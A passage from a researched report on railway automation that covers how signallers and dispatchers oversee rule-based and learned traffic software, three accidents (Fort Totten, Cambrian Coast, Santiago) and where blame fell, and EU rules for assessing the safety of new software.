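Dispatchers can't check a recommended train order against a single right answer, as they can check whether a set of points moved when it should have. In the overtaking example, counting the express's minutes double reversed the best choice, so two competent dispatchers could disagree without either making a mistake. A dispatcher who dislikes a recommendation may have found an error, or may have different priorities from the people who chose the weights.

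The consequences also come late, and often somewhere else. A freight train held for eight minutes may miss its slot at a junction an hour later, in another dispatcher's area. By then other things have probably delayed it too, and the dispatcher who held it may have finished their shift.

Nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option. If the express overtakes a freight train and arrives four minutes late, the dispatcher can't check whether it would have been more or less late had it stayed behind. A simulation can estimate this but, like KI Dispo's preview, it may repeat the errors behind the recommendation.

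Ordinary variation in delays makes it even harder to learn from experience. Suppose a program's usual choice at a junction causes three minutes more delay, on average, than the alternative, and that delays there have a standard deviation of six minutes for other reasons. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a statistician would need about

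*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6² / 3² ≈ 63

cases of each choice. A dispatcher who nearly always accepts the recommendation might take years to see 63 cases of the alternative, and nobody remembers delays that precisely.

### The mistakes British signallers learn to expect

Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a rule-based system, has been in service in British control centres since the late 1980s. It reads the timetable, sets routes for approaching trains and uses programmed priorities to choose between conflicting trains. Unlike ADA-PMB, it acts unless the signaller stops it.

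For *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, Balfe (2010) interviewed eight working signallers and two former ones, and analysed older video recordings of signallers at work. Most interviewees liked ARS and said it worked well when trains were on time, but less well when trains were late or services were disrupted. All the interviewees agreed that it could not decide the order of trains as well as a signaller.

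Some of ARS's mistakes come from missing information. For example, ARS may give priority to a train that cannot move because it has a fault or the line ahead is occupied. Other trains then wait for it. ARS does not report why they are waiting, so the signaller has to work out which train is causing the queue and remove that train from automatic control.

Other mistakes come from old rules. One signaller pointed out that the logic in ARS dated from 1988 or 1989 and took no account of later priorities. The railway had since begun to penalise trains that arrived five or more minutes late. Signallers considered these penalties, but ARS did not. Changing the program required expensive testing, so signallers often had to work around its faults.

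They could do this because the faults recurred in the same places. One signaller mentioned "a couple of dodgy things you've got to watch out for". Signallers often responded by placing a reminder, an on-screen device that prevents a route being set over a piece of track. Reminders are mainly for protecting track that trains must not use, but signallers also use them to stop ARS making a choice they expect to be wrong.

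Errors in the timetable data were harder to anticipate, and some were much easier to see than others. A train's number is blue when ARS controls it and pink when it does not. If a code is missing from the data, ARS does not recognise the train and the number turns pink, so the signaller knows to route it by hand. If a code is wrong, the number may stay blue while ARS sets the wrong route. In one recording, a signaller found that the timetable data took a train through a section closed for engineering work. Balfe found no formal way for control centres to report such errors to the planners, so many remained until they caused delays.

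The interlocking prevents ARS from setting conflicting routes, so mistakes by ARS mostly cause delays. But a fatal accident near Witham in 2013 shows that routing choices can affect people whom the interlocking does not protect. According to Rail Engineer, signallers used a "non-stopping" setting for trains that were due to stop there, because drivers had complained that signals cleared late. The setting kept the red warning lights at a nearby level crossing on for longer, and some users had stopped waiting for them to go out. The signallers did not know about this effect and could not have learned of it from how the trains ran.

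### Do signallers who understand the software trust it more?

Balfe also observed 21 signallers in four control centres as they used ARS in service, noting what each was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and then asked them about their trust in it. On average, they spent 48 percent of the time only monitoring, 9 percent intervening and 22 percent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting. They spent most of the rest on planning and communication. The time spent monitoring ranged from 16 to 73 percent across signallers, and people at the same workstation differed widely even with nearly identical traffic.

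She distinguished active monitoring, in which the signaller sat up and watched the screens, from passive monitoring, in which the signaller leaned back. Active monitoring was more common between interventions. This suggests that signallers save their attention for moments when they expect ARS to need intervention, which is efficient as long as they can predict those moments.

Signallers who intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, and they trusted it more. Their opinions of its competence were similar to those of signallers who intervened more often. Everyone agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, and most thought it performed badly in disruption. Balfe suggests that signallers agree on how good the system is but differ in how well they can understand and predict it.

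The link between trust and behaviour is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared high and low groups on 19 statements for three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons. Nine were statistically significant, but about three would be expected by chance if trust and behaviour were unrelated. Each comparison involved only 12 to 14 people.

The questionnaire also measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS. Six disagreed that it would always make the same decision in the same circumstances, although its fixed rules mean it always will. They had probably seen it treat two situations differently because of a factor they didn't know about. If rule-based automation can look inconsistent to people with years of experience, a machine-learning system will probably be even harder to predict.

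Fewer interventions could mean that a signaller knows exactly when ARS needs correcting, or lets too many errors pass. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to believe ARS was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions, which is slight evidence for the second explanation. But nobody recorded how often ARS was right, so their confidence may have been justified.

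### What happens when a platform closes

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, reports a simulator experiment that measured how signallers worked with different amounts of rule-based automation. Six signallers from a London control centre, each with at least five years' experience there, worked through the same half-hour of traffic three times, once with ARS, once with simpler automation that repeated preset routes, and once with manual control, in varying order. After 15 minutes a platform at a busy station closed. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

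| Mode | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Timetable score for the half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
| Preset routes | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, even after the platform closure, when ARS still routed trains elsewhere in the area. But workload also rose most with ARS, roughly doubling. Signallers who had been less involved suddenly had to route trains around the closed platform. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the increase was the mental effort of getting involved again.

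The scores for ARS and preset routes did not differ significantly, and two of the six signallers did better with preset routes. A railway might therefore get much of the benefit from simpler automation that is easier to predict.

The experiment can't show how well signallers caught errors. The simulator produced one score for the whole half-hour, and the researchers could not measure how reliable ARS was after the closure, so a score of 85 percent could mean that ARS made few mistakes or that the signallers corrected many. Half an hour is also short, since the effects of a real disruption can spread for several hours.

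### The Dutch simulation: more work and less trust

Automation can also make control-room work harder when it changes the trains but doesn't help the staff. Julia Lo and her co-authors, in their chapter of the report by Dressler and colleagues, describe a simulation at the Dutch track operator ProRail. The 13 signallers, 6 dispatchers and 7 drivers worked in seven teams, each planned to have two signallers, a dispatcher and a driver. The simulated area ran from Hoofddorp to Weesp and included Schiphol Airport station.

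Each team worked through two scenarios with today's trains, then repeated both with rule-based ATO driving every train at GoA2. In the delay scenario, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late. In the disruption scenario, a police operation held a train at Schiphol and a set of points failed elsewhere. Average workload on a seven-point scale was as follows:

| Role | Delays, today's trains | Delays, ATO | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, ATO |
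|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Dispatchers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

The increase for signallers and dispatchers was statistically significant in the delay scenario but not in the disruption scenario. Average trust in automation across all roles fell from 3.5 before the experiment to 3.2 afterwards, on a five-point scale. The signallers and dispatchers found ATO's integration into their traffic management system unacceptable for operational use.

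One cause was a change in who deals with small delays. Today a Dutch signaller can set a late train's route a few minutes later without changing its planned times. ATO drives to the planned times, so somebody has to change the plan, and in the simulation the dispatcher did this. The traffic management system did not detect conflicts or suggest solutions, so staff also had to work out the consequences of each change themselves. ARS reduced British signallers' work because it set routes for them, whereas ATO took over driving, which was never the controllers' job.

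The study didn't test whether staff can spot bad advice, because the software gave them none. In the discussions afterwards, signallers said they sometimes found errors in the plan, such as a train scheduled to run at 100 km/h with vehicles limited to 80, and wondered how ATO would deal with them. Planned times also depend on things nobody knows exactly, such as how long a bridge will stay open. A signaller who knows the bridge can allow for this, but the times ATO receives don't show which ones are doubtful.

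Drivers also worried about wrong data and about being blamed for the software's errors. The researchers suggested helping drivers check what ATO is doing by adding information to other applications in the cab or letting each country configure the standard display. Five of the seven drivers accepted that ATO might have to become mandatory, at least in some areas, though some said they might leave the profession if they had to use it all the time.

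The results have serious limits. The ATO sessions always came second and repeated the same scenarios. Participants said that knowing the scenarios made the work easier, so repetition probably doesn't explain the increase in workload. But the staff had only a short introduction to the new functions, most of the signallers and all the dispatchers did not know the area, and the simulator had faults. Any of these could have raised workload and reduced trust.

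All the drivers were test drivers who had used ATO before, so other drivers might react differently. The simulator could not reproduce accidents or other serious incidents. Technical problems sometimes stopped it, so the researchers used no performance data. They also did not analyse the telephone logs or recordings for the report. The study can therefore show how the work felt to the participants, but not how well they did it or whether they missed anything.

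### Working with learned rescheduling software

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing machine-learning software to help staff manage railways, power grids and air traffic. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, the method behind Deutsche Bahn's KI Dispo. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways railway staff might work with the software.

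In the more automated arrangement, the software finds conflicts, decides what to do and carries out the decision. A supervisor reviews how well it performs and changes settings such as the priority of different trains. In the other, the dispatcher and the software decide together. Either can propose a solution, and the other checks it.

These arrangements would give people very different chances of catching an error. A supervisor who reviews overall performance might notice that freight trains have been running later for a month, but would probably miss a single freight train that waited for no reason. A dispatcher who decides each case could notice that mistake, if there is time to look. In joint decisions, though, if the software checks the dispatcher's idea and wrongly rejects it, a dispatcher with automation bias may give up a good solution.

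*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room that presents the evidence for and against several options instead of giving advice that operators can only accept or reject. This is meant to make operators less likely to follow the software blindly or to ignore it. In the overtaking example, such a display could show that the best choice depends on the forecast, so the dispatcher would know to check it. But several options take longer to read than one, and the dispatcher had less than four minutes.

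Under the framework, the software could also let dispatchers explore a problem, prompt them to contribute their own thinking, or show them patterns in their past decisions so that they become aware of their biases. Asking for the dispatcher's view first might be especially useful, because a dispatcher who has already chosen an order can compare the recommendation with it.

Mussi and colleagues also want staff to receive clear feedback on the results of joint decisions. They argue that people may otherwise lose interest, and that feedback helps them judge how far to trust the software. Such feedback would address the problem of late results, but the software would still have to estimate what would have happened under the rejected option.

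These are proposals, and there is still little evidence from railway staff. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary for October 2024 to September 2025, describes a test plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The plan covers simulated failures and cyberattacks, as well as workload, trust and cooperation between people and software. The summary reports technical progress, including work on the railway simulator Flatland, but gives no results from tests with dispatchers or signallers. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) reports that developers demonstrated AI-based conflict detection for traffic controllers at an event in Sweden in May 2026. A demonstration of working software does not show whether its users notice when it is wrong.

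The British studies are probably the best guide for now, but they may make the task look easier than it will be with machine-learning software. Signallers coped with ARS because it made the same mistakes in the same places for years. Mistakes by machine-learning software may follow no such pattern, and retraining could replace the mistakes staff had come to expect with new ones.

### Losing skill when the software handles routine conflicts

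To recognise a bad decision, dispatchers need to know what a good one looks like, and they learn much of this through practice. Suppose a dispatcher resolves 20 conflicts per shift and new software takes over 19 of them. A new dispatcher would then need 20 years to handle as many conflicts as a predecessor handled in one year. The remaining conflicts would probably also be the hardest, because they would be the ones the software could not solve.

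When software only advises, dispatchers still get practice if they work out a solution before reading the recommendation. They get much less if they read the recommendation first and find it reasonable, even though they formally make the decision either way.

British practice gives some protection. Balfe reports that signallers who moved to a centre with ARS had to learn each workstation without it. One signaller said he sometimes switched ARS off when traffic was light, especially at weekends, because watching it was boring. This keeps up the skill of setting routes by hand, but signallers get little practice in dealing with disruption on quiet weekends.

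ARS's weaknesses may have done more to preserve skill. Because it handled late trains badly, signallers kept having to decide the order of trains themselves. A better system would leave them fewer such decisions, so a railway that improved its software might have to provide more simulator practice. Staff also need to learn the software's faults. Balfe found no standard training on ARS, and signallers learned about it from colleagues and experience, so useful knowledge could be lost when people retired.

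Even skilled staff may be unable to take over all the software's work. Two of the people Balfe interviewed said that ARS had allowed managers to give each signaller a larger area. If ARS stops working, a signaller may therefore have more trains than one person can route by hand.

None of these studies measured whether dispatchers or signallers lose skill over time. In the Dutch simulation, drivers named loss of skill as a risk of ATO. The control-room staff didn't, but they spent only one day with a system that made no decisions for them. The lower manual scores in the British experiment are not evidence of lost skill, because setting every route by hand takes time and may have delayed trains even when the signaller chose correctly. A proper test would measure how well the same people make decisions without the software, both before it is introduced and after they have used it for a year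 or more, and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

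## What happened, and who was blamed, when railway automation failed?

Real accidents, unlike simulators, show how investigators and courts treat the people who were closest when the equipment failed. The three cases here happened in Washington in 2009, in Wales in 2017 and in Spain in 2013. In all three, the equipment followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Only the Washington case involved a train driving itself.

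*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on several high-profile accidents and their press coverage to argue that the nearest person takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers). The blog Memex 1.1 applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car, and adds that such people had only limited control over what the system did.

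### Fort Totten: a train that the track equipment lost

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train driving itself towards Fort Totten station ran into the back of a stationary train. The collision killed nine people, including the driver of the moving train (called a "train operator" in Washington), and sent 52 to hospital. The fullest account is *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

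Metro located its trains with track circuits. A transmitter sends a signal into the rails at one end of a section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the signal no longer reaches the receiver and the system treats the section as occupied. Most faults, such as a broken wire, also make an empty section look occupied, which delays trains but keeps them apart.

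The fault near Fort Totten had the opposite effect, making a section of track look empty even with a train in it. The circuit's electronics produced a stray signal that resembled a valid one and reached the receiver without passing through the rails. The fault began on 17 June, after a crew replaced one component and the transmitter's power was turned up. For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train. The trains' momentum carried them into the next section, where the equipment detected them again.

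On 22 June, a driver controlling a train by hand in heavy traffic entered the faulty section at about 40 km/h, where 72 was allowed. The circuit sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, so this one received none. The cab display showed a limit of zero, and the train stopped with its full length inside the section.

The train behind had also stopped, correctly. About 17 seconds later it received a command to proceed at 89 km/h and accelerated automatically.

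### What the driver could see and do

A passenger remembered the driver announcing that there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly. A curve and a fence hid that train from the driver, so she had probably inferred it from experience. She would have expected her own train to move off again, as it did.

Investigators repeated the approach with similar trains at the same time of day. The back of the standing train came partly into view at about 360 metres and fully into view at 143. If the operator had applied the emergency brake at 143 metres, her train would still have hit the other at 39 km/h. Braking three seconds later would have meant an impact at 71 km/h. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed. The NTSB concluded that there was too little time to avoid a collision once the standing train was in full view.

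The partial view gave her a slightly better chance of stopping than this suggests. The two impact speeds imply a stopping distance of roughly 175 metres, so a driver at full speed could have stopped by braking within about seven seconds of the first glimpse. In those seconds she would have had to recognise part of a train beyond a curve, see that it was standing still, and decide that the automatic system would not brake. That system had presumably slowed her train for other trains on many earlier trips. The NTSB cites research showing that people tend to miss failures of automation that has proved dependable, but nothing in its report shows that she was complacent.

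Two other Metro drivers had caught the same kind of failure. In June 2005, a circuit in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn stations failed to detect a standing train. The next train was running automatically. Its driver saw the standing train, noticed that his own wasn't slowing, and stopped about 15 metres short. His train then moved forward into the same section, and the circuit failed to detect it too. The driver behind him braked and stopped with about 6 metres to spare. These incidents are rare evidence that people supervising automation in service can prevent a collision, but they also show how little room there may be to do so.

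### Who else could have prevented it

Metro's engineers traced the 2005 failure to the circuit within hours. They learned that a circuit could pass its test at either end and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so they issued a bulletin requiring a test in the middle as well. Four years later, none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of that bulletin. The NTSB found that doing the middle test after the work on 17 June would have exposed the fault.

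The engineers had also written a program to search past records for trains that seemed to leave a section less than three seconds after entering the next one, which is too fast for a real train. They recommended running it monthly, but Metro could not find any records showing that anyone had.

The crew that did the work on 17 June noticed the circuit flickering between "occupied" and "vacant" and reported it. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but trains kept running. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Fort Totten Metrorail Cases* (2012), crews visited the circuit on three more days without fixing it. Metro argued that it had regarded flickering circuits as a maintenance problem, not a safety problem.

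In the hour before the crash, the control centre's software raised 17 alarms for sections falsely reported as vacant, one of them two minutes before the collision, but Metro had no procedure for responding to them. The software classed alarms of this kind as minor and deleted the messages automatically. Across the network, it produced about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds. Controllers were formally monitoring the system, but the alarms gave them almost no usable information. The NTSB concluded that they could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming.

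### The blame went to Metro and its suppliers

The NTSB said the probable causes were the failure of the circuit and Metro's failure to make sure staff used the better test. The contributing causes it listed included Metro's lack of a safety culture, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance plan and weak oversight by Metro's board and outside agencies. It did not list either driver as a cause. It also criticised Metro for putting much of the responsibility for preventing accidents on frontline staff.

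The driver of the standing train could easily have been blamed. Metro's rules required automatic driving, but he had often refused to use it because he didn't trust it to stop properly at stations. He argued that drivers "have the ultimate and final responsibility for the safety of the passengers". The NTSB rejected this as a reason to ignore the rule. It found that his low speed explained why the train stopped where it did, but that the circuit was failing to detect trains whether they were driven manually or automatically.

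US law bars the NTSB's report from lawsuits for damages over the accident, so the courts had to consider responsibility separately. The dead driver's estate was one of the parties suing in *In re Fort Totten Metrorail Cases*. Three suppliers, Alstom, Ansaldo and ARINC, argued that Metro's negligence in keeping a faulty circuit in service relieved them of liability. Walton, the federal judge, left this question to a jury, because jurors could reasonably find such negligence foreseeable.

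Mass Transit's *DC* reports that Metro and the three companies moved to admit liability more than two years after the 2009 crash, when they had settled seven of the nine death cases. IEEE Spectrum's *2009 DC Metro Fatal Crash* describes this as Metro's first public admission of responsibility.

Metro tested all its track circuits after the accident and found 82 with the same kind of fault. It also expanded its safety staff and began developing real-time alerts for lost trains. Its drivers went back to driving by hand and continued to do so on most lines for nearly 16 years.

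### Washington's drivers return to supervising

According to Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, automatic driving returned to the Red Line in December 2024, to the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025 and to the remaining lines that June. The system is rule-based and roughly corresponds to GoA2. WMATA, the authority that runs Metro, says in *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025) that drivers "will still be responsible for the safety of the customers". The driver in 2009 cited a similar responsibility as his reason for switching the automation off.

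Metro doesn't use automatic driving in bad weather, when workers are on the track, or when trains in both directions share one track, so drivers have to drive by hand in some of the most difficult conditions. Those who drove manually for years should manage this well, but new recruits will have had much less practice.

WMATA announced in June 2025 that automatic driving had caused no safety issues or red signal violations since its return. But its regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, reports a marked increase in station overruns, in which a train fails to stop within the platform and cannot serve it (WMSC, 2026). An overrunning train could hit workers beyond the platform, and passengers might be unable to get out in an emergency. WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025) reports that the regulator held up the extension to other lines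 in April 2025 for this reason. The regulator approved the Green and Yellow lines in May, after Metro began updating train software and checking that drivers followed the rules. Overruns rose again when the last three lines switched to automatic driving.

Metro now downloads the train's data after each overrun to determine whether the train, the trackside equipment or the driver caused it. This is much better than assuming the driver was at fault. But if the software brakes late and the driver doesn't correct it, the same overrun could count as an equipment failure or as poor supervision. To decide fairly between the two, Metro would need to establish when the driver could first have known the train would stop in the wrong place.

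Inspectors have mostly checked whether drivers follow the rules. WMSC's *ATO Inspection Red, Blue, Green and Yellow Line* (2025) reports that every driver inspectors met one morning in May 2025 had completed the required training. The inspectors also saw one overrun and one driver drinking while the train drove itself, which the rules forbid. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) found that all five trains on a shared section in August had switched to manual driving before entering it, as required. These results are encouraging, but a driver could pass both inspections and still miss a failure like the one in 2009.

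The committee that oversaw Metro in 2009 could not compel Metro to follow its own safety plan, and committee members needed Metro's permission to enter its property. The commission that replaced the committee can order Metro to suspend service. It can also withhold approval for automatic driving, as it did in April 2025.

### The Cambrian Coast: speed limits that vanished overnight

No one was hurt when the automation failed in Wales, and a driver exposed the fault. The Cambrian lines were Britain's trial installation of the European signalling system that includes ETCS. Drivers there controlled their trains by hand but read the permitted speed from a screen in the cab.

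On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line without receiving its temporary speed limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, according to the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The limit was there to give people using the crossing enough warning. For example, someone who could see 200 metres along the line would have 24 seconds to cross before a train at 30 km/h arrived, but only 9 seconds if it was travelling at 80 km/h.

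The signalling computer had restarted automatically the previous evening without reloading the limits. A screen still showed them as loaded and ready to send to trains, as Network Rail explains in a summary with the same title. A signaller who checked that screen would therefore have been more confident that trains were getting the limits, when they weren't. Modern Railways reports that signallers had no indication of anything abnormal.

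Train protection could not help either, because ETCS had not received the temporary limits. The driver's display, the automatic brakes and the signaller's screen all depended in some way on the same signalling system, so they were not independent checks.

The fault was discovered when a driver told the signaller that the speeds on his display did not reflect the temporary limits, according to RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). Modern Railways describes these limits as long-standing, which probably made them easier to remember. A driver new to the line, or any driver facing a limit introduced that week, would have been less likely to notice the fault.

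The drivers were best placed to intervene that morning because they knew the line. The signallers could act only after someone told them. Earlier, the railway and its supplier could have required proof that the computer had reloaded the limits before any train ran.

RAIB does not assign blame, and its chief inspector, Simon French, focused on the system. He called the events "potentially dangerous" in his comments on RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast lines* (2019). One recommendation was to define more clearly the railway's role when it buys such systems, including the safety evidence it expects from each supplier and how to keep track of that evidence. RAIB later recorded in a summary that Network Rail had reported completing the work. In letters from the rail regulator, Stewart (2023) closed one recommendation in March 2023, and Stewart (2024) closed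 two more a year later, over six years after the incident.

### Santiago de Compostela: protection that did not cover the curve

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish high-speed train derailed on a curve at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela, killing 80 people and injuring 144. It was travelling at 179 km/h, and the limit was 80 km/h. The driver, Francisco Garzón, was controlling the train manually. The failure was a gap in protection rather than a malfunction, because no automatic system made a wrong decision.

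No system enforced the curve's speed limit as the train approached. ETCS was not supervising the train's speed at that point, so the train relied on ASFA, an older rule-based system that warns drivers at signals and brakes the train if they ignore a restrictive one. The signal before the curve was clear, so ASFA sounded its normal tone and let the train pass at 199 km/h.

Braking in time therefore depended on the driver's attention. By his account, he normally began braking at a signal about 3.6 kilometres before the curve, which is 65 seconds away at 199 km/h. Slowing from that speed to 80 km/h at 0.7 metres per second squared takes about 1.8 kilometres, so he could have started roughly half a minute late and still reached the curve at a safe speed. But the conductor had phoned him about passengers getting off at Pontedeume. According to Crónica Económica, the trial judge found that he lost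 track of where he was and missed signals that could have alerted him.

In July 2024 the court convicted both Garzón, the driver, and Andrés Cortabitarte, the former safety director of Adif, which manages Spain's rail infrastructure. Each received two and a half years in prison, though prosecutors had asked for four, according to Spain in English's *Spanish train driver and safety director convicted over deadly 2013 crash* (2024). The judge found that both had increased a risk they had a duty to prevent and could have avoided. In her view, the missing protection did not excuse Garzón, nor did his answering a non-urgent call excuse Cortabitarte.

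On appeal, the Provincial Court of A Coruña unanimously acquitted Cortabitarte on 23 January 2026, according to *Court clears Adif ex-safety chief in Angrois crash* (Bustos, 2026). The judges considered that he had followed the established standards for opening new lines, according to Ara's *The former head of traffic safety at Adif has been acquitted*. They upheld the driver's sentence. An interview with a victims' lawyer in Ara (2026) describes the result as placing all responsibility on the driver, and *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?* (Bustos, 2026) reports widespread outrage.

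The best argument for the driver's conviction is that he had full control and plenty of time, knew the line had a curve ahead, and had the task of watching for it. But people predictably lose concentration for a minute now and then, and a railway that runs trains at 200 km/h towards an 80 km/h curve should plan for that, which is the best argument against holding him solely responsible. Unusually, the victims' group and the driver's lawyer agreed that the trial had made it clear that Adif had not analysed the risk, Metropolitano reports.

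The acquittal doesn't refute them. An official can follow every standard for opening a line and still leave a dangerous hazard in place if the standards don't require anyone to remove it. The court had to decide whether one man was criminally at fault, a narrower question than whether the railway was safe enough. After the accident, Adif installed beacons on the approach so that ASFA would brake a train that was going too fast. This fairly simple remedy supports the view that the risk could have been prevented without relying on the driver's concentration.

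### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

The three cases give the moral crumple zone less support than its popularity might suggest.

| Case | Nearest person | How much control they had | Where responsibility fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Totten | Driver supervising the moving train | Very little, for a few seconds | Metro, its suppliers and its overseers |
| Cambrian Coast | Drivers reading speeds from the display | Full control, but wrong information | No individual; recommendations on how the railway buys and checks systems |
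| Santiago | Driver controlling the train by hand | Full control, with over a minute to act | Driver and safety director at trial; driver alone after the appeal |

Fort Totten is the clearest counterexample. The driver was in the position Elish describes, supervising a system that failed in a way she could hardly have detected. Yet investigators cleared her, and her estate sued the organisations that had put her there. Santiago looks more like a crumple zone, because the infrastructure manager's official went free and the driver did not. But the driver had far more than limited control, and his mistake was a direct cause. He deserved some of the blame, so calling him a crumple zone requires arguing that it was badly divided.

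On the Cambrian line, the person nearest the fault found it, and nobody was looking for someone to blame. That might have been different if someone had died on the crossing. A driver who had passed it at 80 km/h would probably have had to explain why he followed the display even though he knew the line.

Elish's idea may still be right about other accidents, or about press coverage, which she also studied. The evidence here comes mainly from investigators and courts, which have months or years to look beyond the driver. Three cases can't establish how often blame falls unfairly, but they do suggest that the conclusion depends on who examines the accident. The NTSB and RAIB look for causes that a railway can remove, and they found most of them in organisations. A criminal court has to judge named individuals, and it is easier to prove that a driver failed to brake than that an official should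 have foreseen the need for a beacon.

Physical evidence also helped investigators clear the Washington driver. The brake button was still pressed, and they could reproduce the stray signal with the original equipment. They were fortunate to have this evidence, because her train had no data recorder. In five Metro accidents that the NTSB had investigated since late 2006, only 6 of the 11 recorders on the trains held data from the accident.

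This would be a greater problem with a learned obstacle detector. If it missed a person and the driver also braked too late, investigators would need the recorded images, the exact software version and a record of what the detector showed the driver. If the railway had kept only the speed and brake data, investigators could easily prove that the driver reacted late but might be unable to prove that the detector failed, which would make Elish's prediction much more likely to come true.

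## Who is answerable in law?

In European railway law, the companies that run the trains and the track are responsible for safety, and their suppliers have narrower duties. Individual drivers and dispatchers can still lose their jobs or, as at Santiago, face a criminal trial. But the rules on introducing new software mostly bind companies.

### Each company answers for its own part

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/798* (2016) requires every member state to make infrastructure managers and railway undertakings responsible for safe operation, "each for its part of the system". Infrastructure managers run the track and signalling, and railway undertakings run the trains. Both must have a safety management system that also takes account of risks other companies introduce.

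The safety authority would probably turn first to the train company if an obstacle detector on a locomotive failed to detect someone, and to the infrastructure manager if software in a control centre sent a train onto an unsuitable track. The failure of a trackside camera that warns trains by radio would involve both.

Suppliers must make sure their equipment meets its specified requirements and conditions of use. Any company that learns of a dangerous defect must correct what it can and tell the others. For example, a manufacturer that found its detector missed people in dark clothing would have to warn the railways using it. Article 4, which divides up these duties, does not mention drivers or dispatchers.

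The directive leaves out metros and trams unless a country chooses to include them. Driverless metros therefore often come under national rules instead.

### Who decides whether a change is risky?

Before a European railway installs a detector or a dispatching program, someone has to assess what it does to safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) gives this job to the "proposer", which is usually the train company, the infrastructure manager or the manufacturer. If the change affects safety, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether it is significant, using six criteria:

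- how bad a credible worst-case failure would be, given the other safeguards
- how new the change is to the railway sector and to the company
- how complex it is
- how hard it would be to monitor and correct in service
- how hard it would be to undo
- how much it adds to other recent changes that seemed minor on their own

If the proposer judges that the change is not significant, it only has to record its reasons. A significant change requires a full hazard analysis and a check by an independent assessment body. The proposer therefore decides how much scrutiny the change gets, although the national safety authority supervises how companies apply the regulation.

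A learned detector that replaced the driver's lookout would almost certainly be a significant change, because it is new and complex and its failure could kill people. The case is less clear for a dispatching assistant that only advises, since the interlocking would still block conflicting routes. The sixth criterion is especially relevant to learned components because a supplier might retrain a detector every few months. Even if each version differs only slightly from the last, the proposer has to consider the combined effect of the changes.

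The regulation offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. The proposer can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that has proved safe in use, or estimate the risk explicitly.

Learned detectors fit the first two badly. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that Europe's standards for railway software do not cover functions whose behaviour depends on machine learning. A railway might try to use the human driver as the proven system, which is close to the benchmark that Cogan and colleagues want. However, the regulation requires a comparable system to have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. A driver does the same job in the same weather, but has very different interfaces from a camera and a neural network.

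These methods may change. *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) describes the EU rail agency's preparations for revising them. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, reports that the Commission has presented a draft mandate for the work.

### Why learned components struggle with failure-rate targets

The regulation sets two design targets for explicit estimates. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that kills several people, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once it has demonstrated a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, or one in a billion hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour, or one in about 1,100 years of continuous running.

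Either target could apply to a detector on a driverless train. The proposer has to choose according to the most credible unsafe consequence. Hitting one person on the track would point to 10⁻⁷, and derailing a full passenger train on a boulder to 10⁻⁹.

Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4. Level 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They add that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent, which falls short of these levels.

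Accuracy and failure rates measure different things, so comparing them requires another number, which is how often a train meets a hazard. The rate of dangerous failures is

*r* = *h* × *m*,

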